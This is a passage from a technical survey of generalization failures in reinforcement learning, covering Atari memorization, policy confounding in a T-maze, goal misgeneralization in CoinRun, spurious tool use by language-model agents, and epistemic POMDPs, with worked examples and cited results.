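Atari researchers were already using random starts for another purpose, to stop agents from succeeding by memorization. In a deterministic game, an agent can score highly by repeating a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far, with occasional random changes. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had outperformed the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

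Two kinds of random start were common. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. With human starts, it takes over from a point in a person's game. Scores from the two are not interchangeable, and *Rainbow* (2017) reports them in separate tables. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that no-op starts leave only 30 possible starting states, so memorization is harder but still possible. Machado and colleagues object that the game remains deterministic after either kind of start, and that methods like the Brute still perform well.

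They recommend sticky actions instead. At each time step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. A memorized sequence with 20 changes of action then plays out as planned about once in 315 attempts. In Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308, while a DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148 and the DQN's rose slightly, from 673 to 687. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, uses sticky actions by default. In its tests, they usually lowered the scores of two DQN-type agents but did not change which was better.

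DQNs may still memorize. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural network agents can memorize in a way that sticky actions do not detect. The agents collected objects in small mazes, where the highest possible reward was 2.1. Agents trained on ten mazes earned 2.1 in those and about −0.1 in new ones, while agents trained on 10,000 earned 2.1 in both. When the experimenters tested the agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, the scores barely differed.

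Another experiment randomly assigned a reward or a penalty to each object in a training maze, so nothing an agent learned about one maze could help in another. With up to 1,000 mazes, the agents still earned 2.0 or more in training, so they must have memorized the individual mazes. Sticky actions during training did not prevent memorization, and random starting positions improved performance in new mazes only a little.

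The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of memorization. The Brute memorizes a sequence of actions, which fails as soon as one action comes late. Zhang and colleagues' agents had memorized what to do at each place in a maze. If a sticky action moved them one square too far, they were still in that maze and had usually memorized what to do from there. Sticky actions test whether an agent reacts to what it observes, but only in states near its usual route. Like random starts, they cannot put the agent in an unreachable state.

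The difference also explains why random starts helped so little in the mazes and so much in Amidar. An agent trained on ten mazes has seen too few environments, and starting from other squares does not add new ones. Witty and colleagues' agent always played on essentially the same board and lacked variety within that board, which random starts supplied.

### Taking over from another agent

Witty and colleagues' test of handing one agent's game to another has since become a method in its own right. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, used it on simulated robots that have to move forward without falling. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in each of four environments, 160 in all. They then took states from each agent's best runs, choosing ones in which the robot was moving well, and let another agent take control.

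The results were worst for Humanoid, a two-legged robot that is hard to balance. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, failed in 3.9% of cases when they controlled the robot throughout, but in 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For SAC, an algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Most failure rates were below 5% for Ant, a four-legged robot that seldom falls.

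Another agent had reached each of these states from the same starting position and gone on successfully, so the states were both reachable and recoverable. Lan and colleagues found that each agent held the robot in its own posture and the states visited by different agents hardly overlapped. An agent that took over had to bring the robot from an unfamiliar posture into its own without falling, which it had rarely practised. This shows incomplete exploration more clearly than the unreachable states in Amidar do.

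The value estimates differed from those in Amidar. SAC agents gave their own Humanoid states an average Q-value of 590. When they took over from other SAC agents, they gave an average of 305 to states where they then succeeded and 103 to states where they failed. Where they succeeded, they earned almost exactly what the other agent would have earned, so 305 was too low. Agents therefore don't always overestimate values in unfamiliar states. SAC normally trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets, which may account for some of the difference.

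Lan and colleagues used the lower estimates in states that the agent could not handle to design a remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation. The agent starts some training episodes from states it visited earlier. It picks five promising ones at random and starts from the one with the lowest Q-value. In Humanoid, this cut the failure rate after takeovers from other SAC agents from 38.0% to 5.8%, without more training steps or worse normal performance. When the agent started from a randomly chosen old state, the rate was 19.7%. Starting from states that 16 other agents had visited reduced it to 13.2%, but using states from only one other agent raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent overfitted to that agent's runs. More varied starts had also helped in Amidar, but the reason is clearer here because they gave the agent practice in states like those in the test.

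### Newer agents on changed games

Researchers have since made many more Atari games editable. *Toybox* (2019) rebuilt three of them for experiments on trained agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues introduced HackAtari, which changes a game's memory while it runs and offers more than 200 variations of over 30 games. They focused on changes that should make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

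Every type of agent they tested lost performance across the variations. To compare agents with people, they picked 15 games and one variation of each, choosing variations on which most agents did worse. IMPALA, a 2018 algorithm that they ran with a more complex network than most of the others, lost more than half of its performance on ten of the 15. About 130 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. These players did better on the variation in 13 of the games and worse in two, most clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA did better than a DQN similar to the one Witty and colleagues studied, and its average score on the variations was still above that of a human expert. Agents that make decisions from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties had the smallest overall drop, 20%.

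All these agents failed despite training with sticky actions, which confirms on Atari games what Zhang and colleagues found in mazes. The cause of the failures is less certain than in Amidar. Stopping the cars in Freeway changes the game's rules, whereas filling a segment in Amidar changes only the starting state. In Pong, earlier work had found that agents used the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was, and did worse when the paddle stopped following it. Exploring the original game could not have completely separated the paddle's position from the ball's, because the opponent's program makes the paddle follow the ball.

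In October 2026, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (*JAXtari*) found the same weakness in agents trained with PPO, an algorithm from 2017, on 15 rebuilt games. The agents performed worse under most changes, including simplifications and changes only to how objects looked. Neither study tested Agent57, which had surpassed the human benchmark on the standard Atari games by 2020, or Dreamer, which plans with a learned model of its environment. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows that the problem persists in widely used algorithms, and that a different network or a different way of representing the screen can reduce it.

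Delfosse and colleagues also suggest varying the rules and images at random during training, which would let agents reach states that were unreachable in the original game. This is practical because their versions run fast enough for an agent to complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Witty and colleagues' comparison agents had already benefited from such changes on a small scale, learning to play on boards with filled segments by training on them.

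## A T-maze with ice: false cues from a fixed route

In Amidar, the agent's settled route probably made some screen features appear together even though they are unrelated in the wider game. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding and describe it mathematically in *Bad Habits*. Once a policy has settled, some features predict others, so a neural network can do well in training while ignoring features the task requires. It then fails when something pushes the agent off its route.

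The main example is a small maze. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor, where it sees either green or purple. A green goal and a purple goal are at the far end. Reaching the goal that matches the colour gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and each time step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its location but sees the colour only in the starting square, so it seems to need to remember the colour until it reaches the end.

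A trained agent can choose the correct goal without remembering which colour it saw. After green it moves up at once and follows the upper side of the corridor to the green goal, and after purple it moves down and follows the lower side. As long as it keeps to these two paths, an agent on the upper side must have seen green, so it can choose the goal from its location alone. Other routes are just as short, but the agent can rely on location only if the paths for the two colours do not overlap.

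For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper side to the lower side or vice versa. An agent that uses the signal's colour can cross back by taking a few extra steps. If an agent that goes by location slips onto the purple path after a green signal, it heads for the purple goal. If it slips in every episode, it always gets −1 at the end, which is worse than the average of 0 from picking a goal at random.

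The ice changes how the agent moves, but it only takes the agent to places it could have reached in training. A slip has the same effect as moving down twice from the upper side or up twice from the lower. Suau and colleagues use the term out-of-trajectory generalization for doing well on routes that were possible in training but that the trained agent rarely or never takes. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. One day the corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room, a route it could have taken in training, and comes back with a copy instead of coffee. A wet floor would be a different problem, because the robot never encountered one in training.

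### A signal learned and then ignored

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in ten runs and tested them at intervals with and without ice. Returns rose in both versions of the maze at first, but once the agents had committed to particular paths, their returns on the ice fell.

To test how much the network relied on the colour, the researchers ran it twice at each location, once with the true colour in its input and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities differed. The input was a stack of the last ten observations, and the shortest route takes eight moves, so the colour was still in the input when the agent reached the end of the corridor. Before training, the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right square, near the goals. Its influence there had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared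 by 100,000, even though the colour was still in the input. In the starting square, its influence kept growing.

This differs from the failure on the five-by-five grid, where the agent had never learned the right moves in the far corner. A table with a separate entry for each combination of colour and location would have preserved the learned moves, but in a network all states share weights. Each trip after a green signal strengthens the move towards the green goal in the upper squares, probably in part by changing the weights on the location inputs, which are the same whatever the colour. If no trip after a purple signal passes through those squares, nothing counteracts this change, and the response to location can eventually outweigh the response to colour.

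### Which variables the agent needs

The formal argument treats a state as a list of variables. In the T-maze, that list is the whole history of locations, actions and signals. A representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest, so several states may look the same. It is Markov if, for every state s and action a,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a),

where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. In other words, the dropped variables would not help to predict the reward or what the representation will contain next. A Markov representation is minimal if it cannot lose another variable and remain Markov. In the T-maze, the minimal representation contains the starting colour and the current location.

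A representation is π-Markov if the same equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it may take there, even if they fail elsewhere. Suau and colleagues prove that for every policy and every minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no additional variables and in some cases needs fewer. It never needs more because equations that hold in all states also hold in the states the policy visits. It needs no variables if, for example, the policy never moves the agent, because the state and reward then stay the same.

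That policy is useless, but a good policy may not need every variable in the minimal representation either. In the T-maze, under the best policy described above, the location alone is enough from the first move onwards.

Two causal diagrams of the maze show why. In each, an arrow runs from a variable to whatever it directly affects. The correct goal determines the colour the agent sees at the start. The final reward depends on the correct goal and the agent's final location. Each location depends on the previous location and action. When the agent acts at random, no arrow leads into its actions, so its location carries no information about the colour. An agent on the upper side is as likely to have seen purple as green, and it needs both the colour and the location to predict the reward.

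When the best policy chooses the actions, the diagram has an extra arrow from the colour to the first action. That action determines the next location, which affects all later locations. The location now reveals the colour, so the colour adds no information.

Between these extremes, the colour loses its value gradually. Suppose the agent takes the wrong side of the corridor in a fraction q of its episodes, equally often for both colours. If it always goes to the green goal from the upper side, it earns 1 − 2q on average at the goal. An agent that also uses the colour can earn 1, minus whatever it loses by crossing over. Using the colour therefore adds at most 1 point when q is 0.5 and at most 0.02 when q is 0.01.

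A confounder is a common cause of two things, so one can predict the other without causing it. Here the confounder is the policy, which influences both the agent's current situation and what happens later. To detect confounding, Suau and colleagues compare observing a situation with creating it. An agent that follows the best policy always gets +1 when it arrives at the green goal. If an experimenter put the agent there regardless of the colour, it could get +1 or −1. They prove that a π-Markov representation is always confounded in this sense if it leaves out a variable that the minimal one needs.

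These proofs show only that a shortcut exists. The evidence that networks use it comes from the experiments, including the one that switched the colour.

### When nothing is hidden

The T-maze is partially observable because the colour disappears from view after the first square. Key2Door, another of the test environments, is also partially observable. The agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end, but it observes only its location, not whether it has the key. In training it starts at the end near the key, so once it follows the best route it always has the key by the third square. In the test it starts without the key in a square close to the door, where it had always had the key before.

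Diversion, by contrast, is fully observable. The agent always observes its row and column in a maze with two rows and seven columns. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore which row it is in. In the test, a diversion forces it into the bottom row. PPO failed this test, as it did those in the T-maze and Key2Door, so policy confounding does not depend on hidden information.

A fixed route can also lead an agent to use a variable that the task does not require. In Watch the Time, an example that Suau and colleagues analyse but did not use in their experiments, the agent observes its location and the number of steps so far. If it always starts in the same square and repeats the same moves, it can work out its location from the step count, so it could choose its actions using the count alone. An experiment in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) inspired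 this example. An agent trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog relied heavily on the timer and the moving background. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the same reward of 5,000 in training.

### Why early exploration is not enough

A DQN trains on a replay buffer of past experience, much of which may come from earlier policies. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, it continued to do well in all three tests long after it had found the best route. Suau and colleagues attribute the small gap between its training and test returns to the longer test routes, which incur more step penalties. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, its test performance declined.

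The size of the buffer mattered because the agent explored only at the beginning, with the exploration rate ε falling from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. The buffer discards its oldest steps first, so from step 30,000 the smaller one held only the agent's settled behaviour. The larger one would keep some exploratory steps until step 120,000, which only postpones the problem. PPO keeps far less data than either buffer, and in these experiments it collected 128 steps at a time, about 16 trips through the maze, and discarded them after each update.

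An early burst of exploration therefore does not prevent policy confounding. While the agent moves at random, its location does not predict the colour, so the network has no shortcut to learn. The correlation forms later, as the agent's behaviour becomes less varied, and by then the data no longer include the trips that would break it. To prevent policy confounding, the agent has to keep exploring, or training has to keep using the old exploratory data.

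Continued exploration worked in two of the three environments. When the researchers kept ε at 0.1, a DQN with the small buffer could handle the ice. They could not easily hold PPO's exploration rate constant, so they replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Its returns on the ice then no longer fell. Similar changes helped in Diversion, but neither solved Key2Door.

Figures from a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. They come from a slightly different version of Key2Door with two actions, left and right. An agent that moves at random lacks the key in 16.8% of its visits to the square next to the door. This falls to 0.3% if the agent takes the best action 80% of the time, and to no more than about 0.1% at 90%. Replacing 20% of the agent's moves with random ones still leaves it making the best move 90% of the time, because half of the random moves are correct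 by chance. This much noise therefore hardly ever produces the situation in the test. In the T-maze, however, two wrong moves are enough to put the agent on the other path.

More noise would produce it more often, but enough noise can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should keep further from a cliff's edge. Random actions may also be dangerous outside a simulator. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete answer to policy confounding.

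They also leave open how common it is in realistic environments. They interpret the failures of simulated robots that took over from other agents as a simple form of it, because each agent had trained only in the postures its own policy produced. Lan and colleagues found that even SAC, which rewards varied actions, ended up with a narrow set of successful runs, so continued exploration does not guarantee wide coverage. But the takeover failures would also occur if the agents had just had too little practice in other postures. Unlike the colour-switching experiment, the takeover tests did not show that a network had stopped using a variable it needed.

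### How the advantage function may weaken habits

Suau's follow-up examines a remedy that many algorithms already contain. A policy-gradient method makes an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. The simplest measure is the Q-value, but many methods use the advantage instead:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Subtracting the state's value, V, does not change the average update, but it makes updates from small samples less noisy. Suau argues that it also counteracts policy confounding.

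Suppose the representation Φ makes several states look the same. The value V(Φ(s)) is then an average over those states. In this case, Suau shows that

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of visits to these look-alike states in which the agent is in s and takes action a, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs in the group. If one pair accounts for nearly all the visits, its advantage is close to zero. A rare pair keeps almost its full difference from the others.

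Key2Door gives a worked example. In this version the agent observes whether it has the key, and each step costs 0.01. Suppose the network nevertheless uses only the location, and the agent moves right from the square next to the door. Suau's calculations give these values:

| Probability of the best action | Q-value with key | Advantage with key | Q-value without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
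| 0.5 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful trip pushes the network equally hard towards "move right in this square". Moving right without the key has a Q-value of 0, so it produces no correction. With advantages, the push from a routine success shrinks almost to zero as the policy improves, while a rare failure pushes the network strongly away from moving right.

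Suau tested the idea in Key2Door, the T-maze and Diversion, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, with ten runs for each setting. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the tests. REINFORCE gave similar results. In the T-maze, agents trained on Q-values largely ignored the colour after the starting square, even though their input covered the last 30 observations. Agents trained on advantages used the colour throughout the maze.

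This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. According to Suau, PPO failed because most versions normalize the advantages in each batch, rescaling them to a standard spread before updating the network. If a batch contains only routine steps with tiny advantages, rescaling makes them large again. In Key2Door, PPO with normalization did poorly in the test, which supports this explanation.

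It is less clear why advantages helped in the T-maze. Agents trained on them also kept taking many different routes, whereas agents trained on Q-values settled on one path for each colour. Varied routes alone are enough to keep the colour necessary. The network may therefore have kept using the colour because rare steps had more weight, because the agent's behaviour never narrowed, or for both reasons. Either explanation is consistent with Suau's argument, since Suau also claims that training on Q-values makes a policy settle too aggressively.

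The benefit depends on training with limited samples, because the exact gradient is the same with or without V. Larger batches also improved the test results of agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-maze. The formula also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from the returns the agent received. If they came entirely from a network that ignored the key, they would not reflect the key either. The formula also cannot give weight to a state that never appears in the data. Suau does not claim that advantages are guaranteed to prevent policy confounding, and draws no conclusion about environments more complex than these three.

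### Cues built into the training levels

In the T-maze, the agent's own behaviour creates the false cue, whereas in other experiments the designers put one into the training environments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They placed the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved it for the test, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

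Much like an agent on the ice, an agent in this test moves competently to the wrong place, whereas the Amidar agent mostly stood still. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The cause differs from that in the T-maze, though. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and touching it ended the episode, so the agent could not have found a coin anywhere else however much it explored those levels.

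One way to tell the causes apart is to collect data from an agent that moves at random in the training environments. The coin in CoinRun would still always be at the right-hand end, but the link between colour and location in the T-maze would disappear.

The remedy for a built-in cue is to vary the training environments. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the test results by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin's position varied over the rightmost 20% of the level, agents learned to find it anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

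Language-model agents can also learn cues built into their training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents on 500 factual questions, which typically call for a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which typically call for running code. In one experiment, they added a tag resembling a web index reference to every factual question. When they put the same tag on simple mathematics problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so measuring accuracy alone would barely have revealed the extra searches.

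The agent formed this habit only for web search, which it had learned to use well. Tags associated with code were placed on the mathematics questions, but they caused little unnecessary use of code on factual questions. The agent had made little progress in mathematics during training. The PPO agents in the T-maze likewise began to ignore the colour only after they had learned to use it. Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the unnecessary searches by having another language model flag unnecessary tool calls and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each one.

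## Guessing image labels: uncertainty in a fully observed task

In the Diversion maze, the PPO agent failed although it always observed its row and column. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives a more general reason why full observation does not prevent such failures. After limited training, an agent can observe the whole state and still not know how the environment will respond to its actions, because many possible environments fit its training experience. This uncertainty affects the agent in the same way as hidden information, so the kind of policy that is best in a fully observed task can be a poor choice.

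The first example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never seen. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so a standard algorithm will teach it to rely on the map. In new zoos, it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to peek, but peeking was the worse choice in every training zoo.

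This can happen even when the new zoos are of the same kind as the training zoos. Training in more zoos would improve the robot's map reading, but exploring the same zoos more thoroughly would not.

### A network that repeats its mistake

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label until it guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and none for the right one.

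They trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure, they first filled the DQN's replay buffer with every possible guess for every training picture, a total of 100,000 steps. On new pictures, the DQN either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. A wrong guess does not change the picture, so the DQN got stuck in the same way as the agent that kept walking into the wall on the five-by-five grid.

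The researchers compared the DQN with two other strategies. One started with the DQN's guess and, if that was wrong, guessed at random from then on. The other started with the most likely label and never repeated a wrong one. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN did worst on the new ones.

The size of the difference depends on how often the first guess is right. If it is right for 90% of new pictures, repeating it loses 2 points per picture on average, and switching to random guesses loses about 0.9. Elimination loses between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how soon it reaches the right label.

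The researchers designed the two better strategies by hand, so the experiment shows what the DQN failed to do but not how an agent could learn to do it. Giving the DQN a record of its earlier guesses might not be enough, because once it has learned the label of every training picture, it can get a perfect score without using the record.

### The epistemic POMDP

To work out what the agent should do, Ghosh and colleagues describe its situation as a POMDP, which they call the epistemic POMDP. They construct it in these steps:

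1. Choose a prior P(M), which gives the probability of each environment M that the agent might face. Each M is a complete contextual MDP, with all its pictures or levels.
2. Let D be what the agent could learn from its training contexts. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, P(M | D) ∝ P(M) P(D | M), which gives more weight to environments that fit this evidence.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment M from the posterior, and then a starting state from M.
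4. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends. It observes the state s but not M, which stays the same throughout.

The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. In the guessing game, each M is a labelling rule. All the plausible rules agree on the training pictures but may disagree on new ones. The agent sees the picture but does not know which rule decides whether its guess is right. If every plausible rule gives a picture the same label, not knowing the rule does not hurt the agent's guess.

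The epistemic POMDP is only a way of calculating how a policy will do on average. In reality, the agent faces one environment, which is still an MDP. If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M, then

expected test return of π, given D = average of J_M(π) over environments drawn from P(M | D).

The right-hand side is the return of π in the epistemic POMDP. The equation follows almost directly from the definitions, but it requires the true environment to be a random draw from the prior. The policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP is then the best possible on average, though it may still do badly in the environment the agent faces.

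Known results about POMDPs therefore apply to generalization. The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. If the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to randomize its actions.

### What a wrong guess costs

The article *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes an agent that is unsure whether an image's label is "T-shirt" or "coat". Suppose the posterior probability is 0.64 for "T-shirt" and 0.36 for "coat", with no discounting and no limit on the number of guesses. An agent that rules out labels as it goes guesses "T-shirt" first and, if that is wrong, "coat", so it makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average.

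A memoryless agent guesses "T-shirt" with the same probability q every time. If an option has probability q, an agent needs 1/q attempts on average to pick it, and all but the last are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

0.64/q + 0.36/(1 − q) − 1.

This is lowest when q and 1 − q are proportional to 0.8 and 0.6, the square roots of the label probabilities, so the agent should guess "T-shirt" with probability 0.57 and "coat" with probability 0.43.

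| Strategy | Wrong guesses if it is a T-shirt | Wrong guesses if it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Square-root probabilities | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Equal probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "T-shirt" | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, derived the square-root rule for agents that keep trying until they succeed. In this example, the rule is barely better than tossing a coin. Most of the benefit comes from remembering the failed guess.

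If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, always choosing "T-shirt" would be best. It would be wrong 36% of the time, while the square-root rule would be wrong 48% of the time. The DQN's strategy is therefore right for supervised learning. It fails in the guessing game because the agent can guess again and use what it learned from the last guess.

### Why optimal policies and added randomness can fail

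A policy that is optimal in every plausible environment is also optimal in the epistemic POMDP, but Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal in almost every plausible environment may do worse than acting at random. In their example, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch, for a reward of 1 in environment A and −c in environment B. Suppose A has a probability of 99% and c is 199. Always switching is optimal in A, but its average reward per step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1, while choosing at random averages −0.5. As c grows, the average loss from always switching grows without limit. An agent with memory could switch once and then stay if it received the penalty.

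Another construction shows that the best policy may choose actions that are optimal in none of the plausible environments. The agent can stay for a reward of 0 or choose one of two switches. The first earns 1 in environment A and −2 in B, and the second does the reverse. If A and B are equally likely, each switch has an average reward of −0.5, so a memoryless agent should always stay. An algorithm that learned the best policy for each environment and then chose between the two policies' actions would never stay. Similarly, peeking is not the zookeeper's best strategy in any zoo whose map it can read.

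The best memoryless policy is often random, and some algorithms already encourage randomness with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions. This bonus produces exactly the right policy only when the rewards match the agent's uncertainty. Eysenbach and Levine show that if the reward for each label is half the logarithm of its probability of being right, the agent follows the square-root rule.

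Ghosh and colleagues prove that the same approach can fail badly when the randomness does not depend on what the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent might follow a branching path through 20 forks to reach a goal that is equally likely to be at the far left or far right end. Any other end sends it back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, which takes two attempts on average. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, the average rises to about 15 attempts, or about 68,000 with 100 forks. An agent that never acts randomly always reaches the same end, so it never finds a goal that is elsewhere.

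This is a worst-case result. With a 0.1% chance of a wrong turn at each later fork, the agent would need only about 2.2 attempts with 100 forks. But if the agent acts with any fixed amount of randomness at every fork, it will do almost as badly on a long enough path as an agent that moves entirely at random. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that an agent should act randomly where it is uncertain and predictably elsewhere.

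In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) prove a more favourable result about regularization, the family of methods that includes entropy bonuses. When agents train on a sample of environments drawn from the prior, regularization makes the optimal policy stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the result only a little. Stability limits the gap between training and test performance. The two results are compatible because a small gap does not guarantee a high return.

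### What happens when the prior is wrong

The equation for the expected test return depends on the prior, and nobody knows the right prior for clothing pictures or video game levels. In practice, researchers often train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The choice of network and training method then replaces an explicit prior. LEEP, the algorithm Ghosh and colleagues built on their theory, uses four policies trained on overlapping sets of levels, which they call a crude approximation.

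Some decisions are much less sensitive to a wrong prior than others. In the guessing game, an agent that uses elimination never makes more than nine wrong guesses, however badly it ranks the ten labels. If the probabilities of "T-shirt" and "coat" were really the other way round, it would make 0.64 wrong guesses on average instead of 0.36. The zookeeper's decision is more sensitive. If it believes it can read 99% of new maps but can read only 90%, it will choose the map, as an agent that ignores its uncertainty would, and succeed less often than it would by peeking.

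Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculate how much a wrong prior can cost in a task of H steps. They study Thompson sampling, a method that draws one environment from the current posterior at each step and takes the best action for it. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the right and wrong priors give to any event. If the average reward for every action is between 0 and 1, the wrong prior costs at most

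2H²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the bound is 2 points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, it is 200 points, which exceeds the 100 possible, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the loss grows with the square of H when ε is small enough. They extend the bound to POMDPs, but point out that tiny changes in the prior can greatly change how some Bayesian algorithms behave.

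In a very long task, evidence can correct a poor prior as long as the prior gives the true environment some probability. But Ghosh and colleagues measure performance over a single test episode, which may be too short for this correction. To adapt, an agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. If its first error ends the episode, it cannot learn from that error and can only avoid situations in which it is uncertain, as the zookeeper does by peeking.

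### Unexplored states create the same uncertainty

The DQN in the guessing game had too few training environments, and further exploration could not have helped it. But the epistemic POMDP applies regardless of why the agent's evidence is incomplete.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. If the records cover only some states or actions, many MDPs fit them equally well and differ only in what the records leave out. The agent then has the same kind of uncertainty about unexplored states as the DQN had about new pictures.

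Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle, n steps from each end. The exit is at one end, but no recorded journey reached either end, so both are equally likely. The agent loses 1 point for each step. An agent with memory can walk to one end and, if there is no exit, turn round and walk to the other. That takes n or 3n steps, or 2n on average. A memoryless agent cannot tell whether it has already tried one end, and they prove that it needs at least about n²/2 steps on average. With n = 100, that is at least about 5,000 steps, compared with 200 for the agent with memory.

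The agent could have found the exit by exploring further during training, which would have removed the uncertainty altogether. If it can no longer explore during training, it has to explore during the test.

The theory also assumes that the agent makes full use of its evidence, so it leaves out a cause of failure in earlier examples. Q-learning on the five-by-five grid and PPO in the T-maze did not make full use of their training experience, even though it may have contained enough information to choose correctly without any new exploration.

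### Training agents to adapt

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues also trained an agent to adapt during an episode. The guessing game had not shown that this was possible, because its strategies were designed by hand. In their test, the agent must leave a room with four doors. Only one is unlocked, and the category of a picture indicates which one. Their method trains several value networks and, during the test, gives more weight to those whose predictions match what happens. If a door is locked, the networks that favoured it lose influence, and the agent tries another.

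This agent escaped more often than agents that could not adapt, and often succeeded even when only one of its networks had classified the picture correctly. It tended to try nearby doors first, even if they were not the most likely exits, which saved walking. A cautious agent that avoided actions on which its networks disagreed did worse than a single network, because it often stayed in place without trying any door.

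The same researchers used mazes from Procgen to test how much adapting helps when exploration is complete. The training data included all four moves from every position in every training maze. With 200 training mazes, an ordinary agent solved 96% of them but only 24% of new ones, while the adaptive agent solved 31% of new ones. With 1,000 training mazes, the ordinary agent solved 75% of new mazes and the adaptive agent solved 79%, a difference within the uncertainty of the results. Adding training mazes helped far more than adapting did.

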